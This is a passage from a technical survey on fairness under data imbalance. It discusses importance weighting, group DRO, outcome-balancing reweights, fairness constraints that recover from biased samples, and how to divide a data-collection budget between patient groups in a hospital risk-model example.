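A simple model has to make errors somewhere, and weights influence where it makes them. A large neural network may have enough parameters to fit every training record. Once the loss on a record is close to zero, tripling the record's weight has almost no effect.

Byrd and Lipton (2018) showed this in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* with networks that distinguished photographs of cats and dogs. They weighted one animal more heavily than the other by factors of up to 256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights had no clear relationship to that number. For a typical test image, 82% of the differently weighted networks agreed on the label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their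 random starting point.

Byrd and Lipton took their explanation from theory about simpler, linear networks. If a boundary can separate the two classes perfectly, continued training moves towards the boundary with the widest margin on either side. That boundary depends on where the closest records lie, not on the records' weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later gave a more formal account. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, a penalty on large parameters restored some of the weights' effect because it stopped the network from driving the losses to zero. But the effect then depended on the size of the penalty as well as on the weights, and nobody had a principled way to choose the two together.

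Group DRO has the same problem. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested it on three tasks in which a misleading clue works for most examples. In one, most waterbirds appeared against water and most landbirds against land, and only 56 of 4,795 training photographs showed a waterbird on land. The other tasks were recognising blond hair, where blond men were rare, and judging whether one sentence contradicts another. The accuracy in the worst group was:

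| Task | Ordinary training, run to the end | Group DRO, run to the end | Ordinary training, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| Hair colour | 41.1% | 41.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| Sentences | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Group DRO gained little or nothing in two of the three tasks when training ran to the end, because by then both methods fitted almost every training example, including those in the worst group. When training stopped early, some training errors remained, and group DRO spread them more evenly across groups. It reduced average accuracy by one to three points. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021), Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues roughly matched the best methods of the time with a simpler approach, either weighting groups equally or discarding records from the larger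 ones.

A network that fits every training record is a bad risk model because it has memorised noise, giving each training patient a risk close to 0% or 100%. Developers who want calibrated risks have to stop training early or penalise complexity, and weights do have an effect under those conditions.

Recent work has clarified why. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with only ten. Without weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40 but needed until step 183 to tell the rare ones apart. With weights, it learned all the distinctions at a similar pace and had made balanced progress by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, the delay for the rare classes grows with the square root of the imbalance, so a tenfold imbalance makes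 learning about three times slower. Suitable weights remove the delay, but training ends in the same place with or without them. (Like Byrd and Lipton, they weighted outcomes and not groups of people, but the argument about fitting every record applies to both.)

Another option is to retrain only the last layer of a trained network. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies how best to weight the records for this approach when the last layer has too few parameters to fit every record, so the choice of weights still matters.

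It is still difficult to choose when to stop training and how strong a penalty to use. Idrissi and colleagues found that knowing people's groups mattered more for selecting a model than for training it. Selection involves comparing candidate models on validation data, which are records kept out of training, and an under-sampled group has few of these too. Earlier studies often had plenty of validation examples from the small groups. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, ran image-recognition tests without that many examples and found that the choice of settings became unreliable. The size of the smallest group also limits the theoretical guarantees for the worst group in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026), and more records from the other groups do not relax that limit.

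### Weights that balance outcomes

Kamiran and Calders designed their weights to remove the statistical link between group and outcome from the training data. The weight for a record is

weight = (fraction of records from its group × fraction of records with its outcome) / (fraction of records with both).

The numerator is how common the combination would be if group and outcome were unrelated. A combination that occurs more often than this gets a weight below 1. If the groups have equal base rates, as they have so far for the hospital, every weight is 1 and reweighting has no effect.

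Suppose instead that 10% of the people in group A's records fell ill and 20% of those in group B's, or 11% overall. The two methods then give very different weights:

| | Records | Group weighting | Outcome-balancing weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, ill | 900 | 0.78 | 1.10 |
| Group A, well | 8,100 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Group B, ill | 200 | 3 | 0.55 |
| Group B, well | 800 | 3 | 1.11 |

With outcome-balancing weights, group B's 1,000 records still count as 1,000, so its influence on the average loss does not increase. Its 200 ill people count as 110, and both groups have an 11% illness rate in the weighted data.

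Each ill person in group B counts as 0.55 and each well person as 1.11. Among people in the group with the same predictors, the apparent odds of illness are then 0.55/1.11 times the true odds, or about half. A 20% risk is therefore predicted as 11%, and a 60% risk as 43%. Group weighting does not have this effect, because it gives the ill and the well the same weight within each group.

Statisticians usually express this as a shift in the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the risk. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, give the shift for each group as

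log-odds of the overall base rate − log-odds of the group's base rate.

For group B this is −2.09 − (−1.39) = −0.70, and for group A it is +0.11. The formula is exact for a large sample and a logistic regression that includes group membership, has the right form and has no penalty on its parameters. Small groups move further because the overall base rate is closer to the larger group's base rate.

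### Who pays for the improvement in parity?

Ionescu and colleagues measured the effects of reweighting in 3,000 simulated datasets for each of several conditions. Each dataset had 10,000 people in two groups. One group made up 20% or 50% of the total and had a base rate of about 7%, 10% or 13.5%. The other group's base rate was 10%. The researchers trained six kinds of model, from logistic regression to a small neural network, with and without the weights, and classified anyone with a predicted risk of at least 50% as positive.

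The weights did what their users usually hope for. With logistic regression, they roughly halved the difference in positive predictions between the groups, and they also narrowed the gap in false negative rates. But part of the improvement came from missing more cases in the group with the higher base rate:

| Size of the group with the higher base rate | Shift in its log-odds | Rise in its false negative rate | Extra missed cases per 10,000 members |
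|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the total | −0.26 | 6.1 points | 82 |
| 50% of the total | −0.16 to −0.18 | 3.6 to 5.3 points | 48 to 53 |
| 80% of the total | −0.07 | 2.0 points | 20 |

In the first row, the minority's false negative rate rose from 30.7% to 36.8%. The gap between the groups shrank by about eight points, and roughly three quarters of that came from the rise in the minority's rate. With the other models, the minority's false negative rate rose by 3.9 to 6.2 points. Decision trees had almost no gap before weighting, and the weights created one of 4.3 points. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points in every case, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed these changes.

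The same weights can help a minority a lot when its base rate is lower. In that case, logistic regression's false negative rate fell by 11.2 points for the minority and rose by 2.0 points for the majority. Whether the minority gains or loses therefore depends on its base rate and not on how well the data represent it. Neither group was under-sampled in these simulations, since the training and test data had the same mix.

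The size of the harm in a real application is harder to predict. The simulations used only one threshold, 50%, while doctors often act at much lower risks, such as the 10% used with ADNEX. The simulations also included group membership as a predictor, and the other predictors were unrelated to it. If a hospital leaves ethnicity out of its model, the weights can act only through variables correlated with ethnicity, and Ionescu and colleagues warn that the effects may then differ. They suggest considering a separate threshold for each group if the goal is equal false negative rates, since this targets those rates directly.

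### When cases are missing from the labels

The simulations assume that the recorded outcomes are correct. Ionescu and colleagues point out that the conclusion can reverse if they are not, and give postpartum depression as an example. If a minority group has a higher rate of depression and doctors record its cases accurately, the weights will make the model miss some of them. If women in the group are less likely to be screened, the group's recorded rate will be lower than its true rate, and the weights may correct part of the error by raising the group's predicted risks.

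How well outcome-balancing weights correct for missed diagnoses depends on the true rates. Suppose that 20% of people in both groups are ill but doctors diagnose only half of the cases in group B, so its recorded rate is 10%. The overall recorded rate is 19%, and the weights raise group B's apparent rate to 19%, very close to the true 20%. Now suppose that group B's true rate is 40% and doctors again diagnose half of its cases. Its recorded rate is 20%, the same as group A's, so all the weights are 1 and the error remains. If group B's true rate were 50%, its recorded rate would be 25%, and the weights would reduce an estimate that is already far too low.

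So under-recording alone does not justify the weights. They work well in the first case because the true base rates are equal, which Avrim Blum and Kevin Stangl also assume in their theoretical model of biased data. Even then, the weights correct only the overall level of risk. If doctors overlook certain patients in group B, such as those with unusual symptoms, giving more weight to the diagnosed patients will not help the model identify the ones they missed.

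### Balancing rare outcomes

Developers also balance outcomes without considering groups, because they worry that a model will ignore an illness few patients have. They might duplicate the records of ill people, discard records of well people, or create artificial cases by interpolating between real ones, a method called SMOTE. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) tested all three methods on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients in total. Each time, they made ill and well people equally common in the training data and left the test data unchanged.

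In the study, changing the balance of outcomes did not improve how well the models ranked patients. The median change in AUC was between −0.002 and −0.01, depending on the method. The median Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted risk and outcome, rose by between 0.029 and 0.080, a large increase for a rare illness. The study did not compare groups of patients, so it cannot show whether any group gained or lost.

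In one of the datasets, 4% of 45,431 people had undiagnosed diabetes. Making the outcomes equally common multiplies the odds of illness by 0.96/0.04 = 24, which turns a 4% risk into 50% and raises the log-odds by 3.18. When Andersen and colleagues duplicated the records of ill people and trained a model based on decision trees, its predictions on the test data were too high by 3.27 in log-odds, close to the expected 3.18. The AUC stayed at 0.83, but the Brier score worsened from 0.027 to 0.162.

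Only one model, which predicted low blood sugar in intensive care, had a clearly higher AUC after resampling. Discarding records of patients without low blood sugar raised its AUC from 0.88 to 0.91 but worsened its Brier score from 0.016 to 0.118.

Developers can subtract a known shift from the log-odds, but that may not be enough. Andersen and colleagues cite earlier simulations in which recalibration did not fully repair models trained on balanced outcomes, although they did not test recalibration thoroughly themselves. They also tried only equal numbers of ill and well people, and a milder adjustment might do less damage. They advise training on the original data where possible and, if the model misses too many cases, lowering the threshold, which catches more cases without changing the predicted risks.

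## When can a fairness constraint recover what the sample has lost?

A fairness constraint can sometimes lead training to the right decisions even when the data are biased. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, proved this for a group whose members are less likely to appear in the data if they have the outcome. Under certain conditions, training with an equal opportunity constraint finds the best possible decision rule even when most group members with the outcome are missing. The theorem addresses only this selective loss, so it offers no remedy for a group whose records are few but representative.

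### A group with missing positives

The theorem applies better to common outcomes than to rare ones, so suppose the hospital now wants to predict which emergency patients will need a bed. Group B makes up a quarter of these patients. Patients who need a bed are the positives, and the rest are the negatives.

Blum and Stangl's model has two levels of risk. High-risk patients are positive with probability 1 − η and low-risk patients with probability η, where the noise η is below one half. The best rule flags every high-risk patient and nobody else, and is wrong for a fraction η of people. The two groups have the same noise and the same proportion of high-risk patients, so their base rates are equal. However, the signs of high risk may differ between the groups, so each needs its own rule. Group A's records are a fair sample. In group B, positives are removed at random, and each stays in the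 data with probability β.

Let η and β both be 1/3, and let half of each group be at high risk. For every 1,800 patients in group B, the numbers are:

| | Positives among patients | Negatives among patients | Positives in the records | Negatives in the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 600 | 300 | 200 | 300 |
| Low risk | 300 | 600 | 100 | 600 |

Most high-risk patients in group B need a bed, but most of the high-risk group B patients in the records did not. A model trained in the ordinary way therefore makes fewer errors on the records by flagging none of them. It flags no low-risk patients either, so it misses all 900 people in group B who need a bed.

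Collecting more records from the same source or weighting the groups would not change the ratio of 200 to 300. In general, ordinary training fails in this way when (1 − η)β is less than η. With noise of 1/3, it fails once the data have lost more than half of group B's positives. Without noise, it never fails in this way, because every high-risk patient left in the records is a positive.

### How equal opportunity prevents the mistake

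A model that flags nobody in group B has a true positive rate of zero there, so equal opportunity would require it to flag no positives in group A either. That would be expensive, because group A's data are clean. For the same 7,200 patients, group A has 2,700 at high risk, of whom 1,800 are positives and 900 are negatives. The errors on high-risk patients in the records are:

| Rule for both groups | Errors in group A | Errors in group B | Total |
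|---|---|---|---|
| Flag high-risk patients | 900 | 300 | 1,200 |
| Flag nobody | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |

Flagging nobody prevents 100 errors in group B but adds 900 in group A, so training with the constraint produces a model that flags the high-risk patients.

This works only if the best rule satisfies the constraint on the incomplete records. It does, because the positives disappeared at random. The rule flags 600 of the 900 positives among group B's patients and 200 of the 300 that remain in the records, so its true positive rate is 67% in both cases. The rate in group A is also 67%.

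Blum and Stangl also had to show that no other permitted rule does better on the records. They start with any pair of rules, one for each group, that satisfies equal opportunity. Each rule can differ from the best one by missing some high-risk patients, by flagging some low-risk patients, or both. If a rule does both, they reduce the two kinds of mistake together, in a proportion that keeps the true positive rate fixed, until only one kind is left. This lowers the number of errors. Equal opportunity then requires both groups to have the same amount of the remaining kind. Since errors change linearly with that amount, the lowest total must be at one end of the range, so the only candidates are the best rule, flagging nobody and flagging everybody.

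The hospital could easily overlook the improvement. On the 6,600 surviving records, the ordinary model is wrong 31.8% of the time and the constrained model 33.3%, so a developer who compared them on held-out records from the same source would choose the ordinary model. Among the 7,200 actual patients, however, the ordinary model is wrong 37.5% of the time and the constrained model 33.3%.

### When the constraint is strong enough

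If group B makes up a fraction r of the population, training with equal opportunity recovers the best rule when

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)β − η) > 0.

The first part is what training gains in group A by flagging high-risk patients, and the second is what it gains in group B. The second part is negative whenever ordinary training would flag nobody there. For the hospital, r is 1/4 and the sum is

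0.75 × 0.333 + 0.25 × (0.222 − 0.333) = 0.222,

so the constraint works. It fails if r = 0.4, η = 0.4 and β = 0.1, because the sum is then

0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × (0.06 − 0.4) = −0.016.

In that case the constrained model flags nobody in either group. Ordinary training would have found the right rule for group A, so the constraint makes the result worse. Such failures require a lot of noise. If group B is less than half of the population and η is below 1/3, the condition holds for every β above zero.

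Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, proved that the condition is necessary as well as sufficient. They describe the constrained model as a pair of risk thresholds, one for each group. In group B's records, high-risk patients appear to have a 40% risk and low-risk patients a 14% risk. The usual threshold of 50% flags neither, but any threshold between 14% and 40% flags only the high-risk patients. In effect, equal opportunity lowers the threshold for group B.

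The constraint does not correct the predicted risks. A high-risk patient in group B still appears to have a 40% chance of needing a bed when the true figure is 67%. This matters to a hospital that wants calibrated probabilities and not just a list of patients to flag. The theorem also treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad, but doctors who use a threshold of 10% clearly consider a missed case worse.

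Real patients do not come in two levels of risk, but the same reasoning gives a rough idea of what happens when risks vary smoothly. Suppose the true risks have the same distribution in both groups. Equal opportunity then makes the model flag people above the same true risk in each group. The threshold with the fewest errors on the records is

1 / (2 − r(1 − β)).

With r = 1/4 and β = 1/3, the common threshold is a true risk of 54.5%. Ordinary training would set the threshold at 50% for group A, which is correct, and at 75% for group B. The constraint therefore removes most of the error in group B and adds a little in group A. Blum and Stangl get exact recovery because nobody in their model has a true risk between 50% and 54.5%. Their condition requires the risk of high-risk patients, 1 − η, to be above the common threshold. In the failing example, that risk is 60% and the threshold is 61%.

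Sharma and Deshpande extend the theorem to noise that varies from person to person, up to a maximum that replaces η in the condition, as long as the base rates are equal and the best rule still satisfies equal opportunity. For arbitrary distributions of risk, they consider a model that can decline to classify people whose risk is close to 50%. If that model satisfies equal opportunity among the people it classifies, the constraint recovers its decisions for them under the same condition. With a maximum noise of 1/3, however, the model would decline to classify anyone with a risk between 33% and 67%.

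Another of their results covers any type of model whose best version would withstand small changes in the data, but it allows the loss of records to be only slightly selective. In their illustration, the survival rates of positives and negatives can differ by no more than 5%, so the result would not cover the hospital, where a third of group B's positives and all of its negatives survive. They also consider data that pass through several biased stages, where losses compound. If each of three stages keeps half of group B's positives, only an eighth remain.

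### Mislabelled positives and other remedies

Group B's positives can also be in the sample but mislabelled. For example, doctors may have sent home some patients who needed a bed, and the hospital recorded them as not needing one. Blum and Stangl write ν for the probability that a positive in group B gets a negative label. Mislabelling positives does more damage than losing them, because each mistake removes a positive and adds a negative. With noise of 1/3, ordinary training stops flagging high-risk patients in group B once the hospital has mislabelled more than a quarter of the group's positives, or lost more than half of them.

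Which remedy works depends on the fault:

| Remedy | Missing positives | Mislabelled positives | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Yes, under a condition | Yes, under a condition | Yes, under two conditions |
| Equalized odds | Yes, under the same condition | No | No |
| Demographic parity | No | Yes, under the same condition | No |
| Extra weight for group B's positives | Yes | Yes | Not always |

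**Equal opportunity** works in all three cases because it uses only the positives that remain and still have the right label. As long as these are a random selection of group B's positives, the best rule's true positive rate does not change. When positives are both missing and mislabelled, and negatives may be missing too, the condition becomes a pair of inequalities:

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋) > 0
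(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2ν)) > 0

Here β₊ and β₋ are the survival rates of positives and negatives. The first inequality rules out flagging nobody, and the second rules out flagging everybody. Both inequalities hold for any survival rates above zero and any ν below 1 if group B is at most a quarter of the population and η is below 1/3.

Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates. These rates are unaffected when positives are missing from the sample, but they change when positives are mislabelled as negatives. If the hospital mislabels half of group B's positives, the best rule appears to have a false positive rate of 44% in group B and 33% in group A. The rule therefore violates the constraint, even though the extra false positives in group B are correct predictions.

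Demographic parity fails when high-risk patients are missing from group B's records, because the missing records lower the share of high-risk patients in that group. The best rule flags half of group A but only 500 of the 1,200 people recorded in group B, or 42%. To make the rates equal, the model has to flag low-risk patients in group B or pass over high-risk patients in group A. This happens even without noise, when ordinary training would have found the best rule.

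Blum and Stangl say that demographic parity also fails when positives are mislabelled, but this appears to be a mistake. Mislabelling removes nobody, so the best rule still flags half of each group. A later theorem by Sharma and Deshpande shows that demographic parity then allows recovery under the same condition as equal opportunity. The theorem also allows recovery in some cases where positives are missing, but only because its rates cover all the original patients, including those missing from the records.

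**Reweighting** here differs slightly from both methods in the previous section. The hospital gives extra weight only to group B's positives, enough to match group A's ratio of positives to negatives. Group A has equal numbers of each, while group B's records contain 300 positives and 900 negatives, so the weight is 3. The 200 high-risk positives in group B then count as 600 against 300 high-risk negatives, and ordinary training finds the right rule.

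Unlike equal opportunity, these weights correct group B's data directly, so they do not depend on group A being large enough. In the example where the constraint failed, giving group B's positives a weight of 10 would work. But weights can fail when two faults in the data offset each other. Suppose there is no noise and 600 of 2,400 patients in group B are positives. The sample omits two thirds of the negatives, leaving 600, and the hospital mislabels half of the positives. The records now have 300 positives and 900 apparent negatives, so a quarter of them are positive, just as in group A, and the weight is 1. But the high-risk patients are split evenly between 300 positives and 300 apparent negatives, so flagging them does not reduce the training error. If the hospital mislabelled slightly more than half, the model would flag nobody in group B. Equal opportunity still recovers the right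 rule here.

### How many records does it take?

The theorem assumes unlimited data. Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, tested how much is enough in practice. They simulated two groups, with group B making up 20% of the population and noise of 0.4, and trained a logistic regression with seven parameters. They then deleted between none and nearly all of group B's positives from the training data and imposed equalized odds, which should work as well as equal opportunity for this fault. (Their statement of the condition leaves out the final −η, but their settings also satisfy the correct version.) For each size, they averaged 50 runs and measured how often the model made the same decision as the best rule on unbiased test data:

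| Training records before deletion | Average agreement with the best rule | Comparison with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 83.7% | Often worse when few or a moderate number of positives were missing |
| 3,000 | 94.2% | Worse when 20% or fewer of the positives were missing |
| 30,000 | 98.2% | Better at almost every level of loss |

With 300 records and 90% of group B's positives deleted, the model agreed with the best rule for only about 64% of people in group B. This is unsurprising because group B would have had about 60 records before the deletion, half of them positives, which leaves about three positives. A true positive rate calculated from three people is almost meaningless, and the constraint forces the model to match it.

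These simulations use a single, high noise level, at which even the best rule is wrong 40% of the time. A hospital with better predictors might need fewer records, but one whose model has far more than seven parameters, as many risk models do, might need more. A constraint also seems least useful when the loss is small, because it adds variance while ordinary training is still nearly right.

### When the groups really differ

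Equal base rates are the theorem's most important assumption, and the hospital cannot confirm it from its records. In the hospital's data, 50% of group A and 25% of group B needed a bed. If the true rates are equal, the records are missing two thirds of group B's positives, and the hospital should flag the group's high-risk patients. But if the records are complete, those patients have only a 40% chance of needing a bed, and flagging them produces more false alarms than correct predictions. The hospital needs outside evidence, such as a survey of the whole population, to know which is true. Blum and Stangl think that equal rates are plausible in some settings, such as when groups commit an offence at similar rates but police arrest them for it at very different rates.

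When base rates differ, the best rule usually breaks the constraint. If a fraction p of a group is at high risk, the best rule's true positive rate is

p(1 − η) / (p(1 − η) + (1 − p)η).

In one of Akpinar and colleagues' simulations, 80% of group A and 50% of group B were at high risk. With noise of 0.4, the formula gives true positive rates of 86% and 60%, so equalized odds rules out the correct decisions. Even with 30,000 training records, the constrained model agreed with the best rule for only 42% of people in group B, below the 50% expected from random guessing. This happened even though the noise had brought the two groups' base rates close together, at 56% and 50%.

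Unequal noise causes the same problem. Suppose doctors seldom order an informative test for group B, so noise is 0.3 in group B and 0.2 in group A. If half of each group is at high risk, the best rule's true positive rate is 70% in group B and 80% in group A. Satisfying equal opportunity then requires worse decisions than the best available, even if no records are missing.

The positives must also disappear at random within the group. Suppose the sickest patients in group B tend to go to another hospital, so the records include only 100 of the 600 high-risk positives but 200 of the 300 low-risk ones. A third of the positives remain, as before, but the best rule now finds only 100 of the 300 recorded positives. Its true positive rate appears to be 33% in group B and 67% in group A, so the constraint excludes this rule. Losses that depend on how ill people are may well be more common than random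 ones.

Blum and Stangl's model also limits the base rate to between the noise rate η and 1 − η. If an illness affects 10% of patients, the noise rate can therefore be at most 10%, so every high-risk patient must have at least a 90% chance of having the illness. Few medical risk models can identify anyone with that much certainty. For many rare illnesses, no patient has a risk above 50%, so the rule with the fewest errors flags nobody.

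### Why mere scarcity is different

Suppose the hospital loses two thirds of group B's records at random, both positives and negatives. The 600 positives and 300 negatives at high risk become 200 and 100. Positives still outnumber negatives two to one, so with enough data and a separate rule for each group, ordinary training finds the right decisions without a fairness constraint.

A fairness constraint does not remove the variance caused by having too few records. Akpinar and colleagues randomly deleted 99% of group B from a training set of 30,000, which left about 60 people in the group. Even with an equalized odds constraint, the model agreed with the best rule for only 69% of group B. When they deleted less of the group, agreement was above 90%.

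Scarcity can also cause bias when both groups must share one rule. Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?*, studied this case and found that a constraint can either help or harm. They first consider a constraint that makes the average loss equal across groups. In the earlier symptom example, where the risk was 30% in group A and 60% in group B, this gives the same 50% estimate as group DRO. With squared error, the results are:

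| Method | Shared estimate | Loss in group A | Loss in group B | Average over patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 33% | 0.211 | 0.313 | 0.242 |
| Group weighting | 39% | 0.218 | 0.284 | 0.238 |
| Equal losses | 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The fairness constraint helps group B but makes predictions worse on average. Maity and colleagues' formula implies that it would improve the average only if group A made up less than about 62% of the patients, and group A makes up 70%. Group weighting does better because it uses the population shares, which the constraint does not use.

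A constraint can recover the best model exactly only if that model satisfies the constraint among the people it will serve. That condition fails here, because even the 39% estimate gives the groups different losses. For constraints like equalized odds, Maity and colleagues add a second requirement. They split the difference between the training data and the population into two parts. The constraint cancels the first part, whatever its size, but the second must be too small to change which model is best. The second part is zero if sampling has changed the mix of groups among positives and among negatives but not the overall base rate.

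In a simulation that met these requirements, each group made up half of the population, but one group's share of the training data ranged from 2% to 50%. With an equalized odds constraint, accuracy in the population barely changed across that range. Without it, accuracy fell to about 75% when the group made up 2% of the data. So a fairness constraint can correct for scarcity when a shared rule would otherwise follow the majority in the training data, provided the best shared rule treats the groups equally well.

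### Tests on real data

Real datasets seldom allow a proper test, because researchers would need to know the outcomes that the sample lost or recorded wrongly. One way round this is to change the test data. Maity and colleagues trained models on the COMPAS data to predict reoffending, with four groups defined by race and sex. They then tested the models both on defendants in the original proportions and on a sample with equal numbers from each group. Accuracy over 100 random splits was:

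| | Equal numbers from each group | Original proportions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight equalized odds constraint | 65.2% | 66.0% |
| Loose constraint | 63.4% | 66.8% |

The tight constraint gained 1.8 points on the balanced sample and lost 0.8 on the original one. Census income data showed the same pattern. But courts do not see equal numbers of defendants from each group, so the gain applies to a population the researchers constructed. They also assumed that the recorded outcomes were correct.

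*ABCFair* (2024) avoids the second problem by using school-performance data with two sets of labels, one biased and one unbiased. As fairness increased, models trained on the biased labels became less accurate when evaluated on those labels but more accurate when evaluated on the unbiased ones. The methods with the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones. These results support Blum and Stangl's broader argument that fairness and accuracy need not conflict when the data are biased, though they concern wrong labels rather than missing people.

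Developers can describe how they think the bias arose and train the model to predict the unbiased outcomes, instead of imposing a constraint. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) does this with a probabilistic model of how true values turned into recorded ones. As with reweighting, success depends on describing the bias correctly.

Tests on health data also suggest that a fairness method has to match the problem it is meant to correct. *FairSelect* (2026) evaluated fairness methods on synthetic and real clinical data. Individual methods reduced disparities in datasets designed to fit their assumptions, but otherwise their effects depended heavily on context.

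Hospitals often cannot impose a constraint during training. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) points out that a vendor may control the model and give its customers only the predictions. The hospital can then choose a separate threshold for each group to satisfy equalized odds. In Akpinar and colleagues' simulations, this worked about as well as constrained training when the theorem's assumptions held. When base rates differed or the data had other faults, the two approaches could produce different decisions, partly because constrained training could accept a small violation of equalized odds to improve accuracy.

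## How much new data does a group need, and how should a budget be divided?

Weights and fairness constraints don't add to the hospital's 1,000 records from group B. If it can pay for new records, it has to decide how many to collect and from whom. An extra record usually helps a group more when the group has few, but it may also cost more to collect. A model can also learn some of what applies to group B from group A's records.

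### A group's own records and everyone's records

Rolf and colleagues describe the error in a group g as

error = σ² × n_g^(−p) + τ² × n^(−q) + δ.

Here n_g is the number of records from the group and n is the total across all groups. The constants σ² and τ² measure how much each kind of record matters, p and q measure how quickly extra records reduce the error, and δ is the floor. The learning curves described earlier have only the first term and the floor.

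If the hospital trained a separate model for each group, group A's records would do nothing for group B, and τ² would be zero. If the groups did not differ in any way that affects prediction, and the model reflected this, σ² would be zero. Most models are somewhere in between. Rolf and colleagues give the example of a linear model in which each predictor has the same effect in both groups, but each group has its own intercept, or starting level. With d predictors, the expected squared error in group g is roughly

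noise × (1 + 1/n_g + d/n).

Only the group's own records help to estimate its intercept, while all the records help to estimate the shared effects. For group B in the hospital's data, with 20 predictors, the intercept term is 1/n_g = 0.001 and the shared-effects term is d/n = 0.002. Another 10,000 records from group A would halve the shared-effects term but leave the intercept term unchanged. With separate models, group B's 1,000 records would have to determine all 21 parameters, and the sum of the two terms would rise from 0.003 to about 0.021.

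### The best mix for a fixed number of records

If the total number of records is fixed, its division between the groups affects only the first term. Rolf and colleagues show that the average error over all patients is lowest when each group's allocation is

(population share × σ²)^(1/(p+1)), divided by the sum of the same quantity over all groups.

If σ² is the same in both groups and p = 1, group B's best allocation is √0.3 / (√0.3 + √0.7), or about 40%, although the group makes up only 30% of the patients.

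This is because returns diminish. When p = 1, one more record lowers a group's error by about σ²/n_g². In a sample of 3,000 records from group B and 7,000 from group A, an extra record from group B lowers the average error in proportion to 0.3/3,000², and one from group A in proportion to 0.7/7,000². The reduction from group B's record is 2.3 times as large, so replacing some of group A's records with group B's lowers the average error until the two reductions are equal.

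The table gives the part of the error that depends on the mix, in units of σ²/n:

| Group B's allocation | Group B | Group A | Average over patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.0 | 1.1 | 3.8 |
| 30% | 3.3 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 40% | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Raising group B's allocation from 10% to 30% nearly halves the average. Raising it further to 50% hardly changes the average but cuts group B's own figure by another 40%. A hospital that cares about group B in particular can therefore go well past the group's population share while barely worsening the average, though group A loses some accuracy.

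The 40% depends on the assumptions. If σ² is twice as large in group B, the best allocation is 48%. If instead only p changes, the best allocation is 36% when p is 1/2 and approaches the population share of 30% as p approaches zero.

In 1934, Jerzy Neyman published a similar rule for surveys, which divides a sample in proportion to each group's population share multiplied by the standard deviation of its outcomes. With equal standard deviations, group B would get 30% instead of 40%. The results differ because a survey estimates a single average for the whole population, so a group's sampling variance counts in proportion to the square of its population share. A risk model makes predictions for individual patients, so a group's error counts in proportion to the share itself. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) derives a rule of this kind for a model that serves two groups.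 Under that rule, a group gets more of the sample if its outcomes are noisier or if the planner gives its welfare more weight.

The hospital already has 9,000 records from group A and 1,000 from group B. With equal constants, one more record from group B lowers the average error about 35 times as much as one more from group A if p = 1, and about 12 times as much if p = 1/2. If p = 1, all new records should come from group B until it has about 5,900, which means collecting about 4,900.

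### Weighting compared with a better mix

Group weighting leaves n_g at 1,000, so we would expect it to help less than new records would. Rolf and colleagues tested this on five datasets: photographs of animals and vehicles, images of skin lesions, book reviews, online courses and census income. For each dataset, they fixed the total number of training records (between 3,897 and 50,000) and varied one group's share from 0% to 100%. They compared ordinary training with group weighting on all five datasets, but ran group DRO only on the two image datasets.

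The average error was high mainly when a group's share of the training data was very small or very large. In the photographs, where the task was to tell things that travel by air from things that travel by land, the average error rose sharply when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training data. For skin lesions, it rose when fewer than 20% of the images came from patients aged 55 or over. Between these extremes, the average barely changed, but the errors in the separate groups changed considerably, much as in the table above.

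Weighting helped mainly in the image tasks, when one group was nearly absent. Group DRO was also most useful with such lopsided mixes. It reduced the errors in individual groups more than weighting did, and sometimes reduced the average error too. Starting with a better mix helped more than either method, and with a good mix neither had much advantage over ordinary training. The best mix was about the same for every method.

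They also found that a nearly absent group could fare worse when the model used group membership as a predictor. This fits the example with separate intercepts, because the model then has to estimate something specific to that group from very few records.

The experiment treats records from both groups as equally easy to get. A hospital has to pay for new records but not for reweighting the ones it has, so it makes sense to try reweighting first.

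Equal group sizes do not always produce the fairest model, according to studies cited in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025). One of these studies attributes this to the task being harder for some groups than for others.

### Estimating the best mix from a pilot sample

The formula requires constants that nobody knows before collecting data. When Rolf and colleagues fitted them to the five datasets, the exponent p was about 0.5 for the photographs, but between 0.02 and 0.21 for the reviews, courses and incomes. For women in the income data it was 0.018, so doubling the number of women's records would reduce the first term of their error by about 1%. This agrees with the other studies of these data, which found that the mix of men and women hardly mattered. The exponents also differed between groups, whereas the formula for the best mix assumes they are equal. In addition, quite different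 sets of constants could fit the same results.

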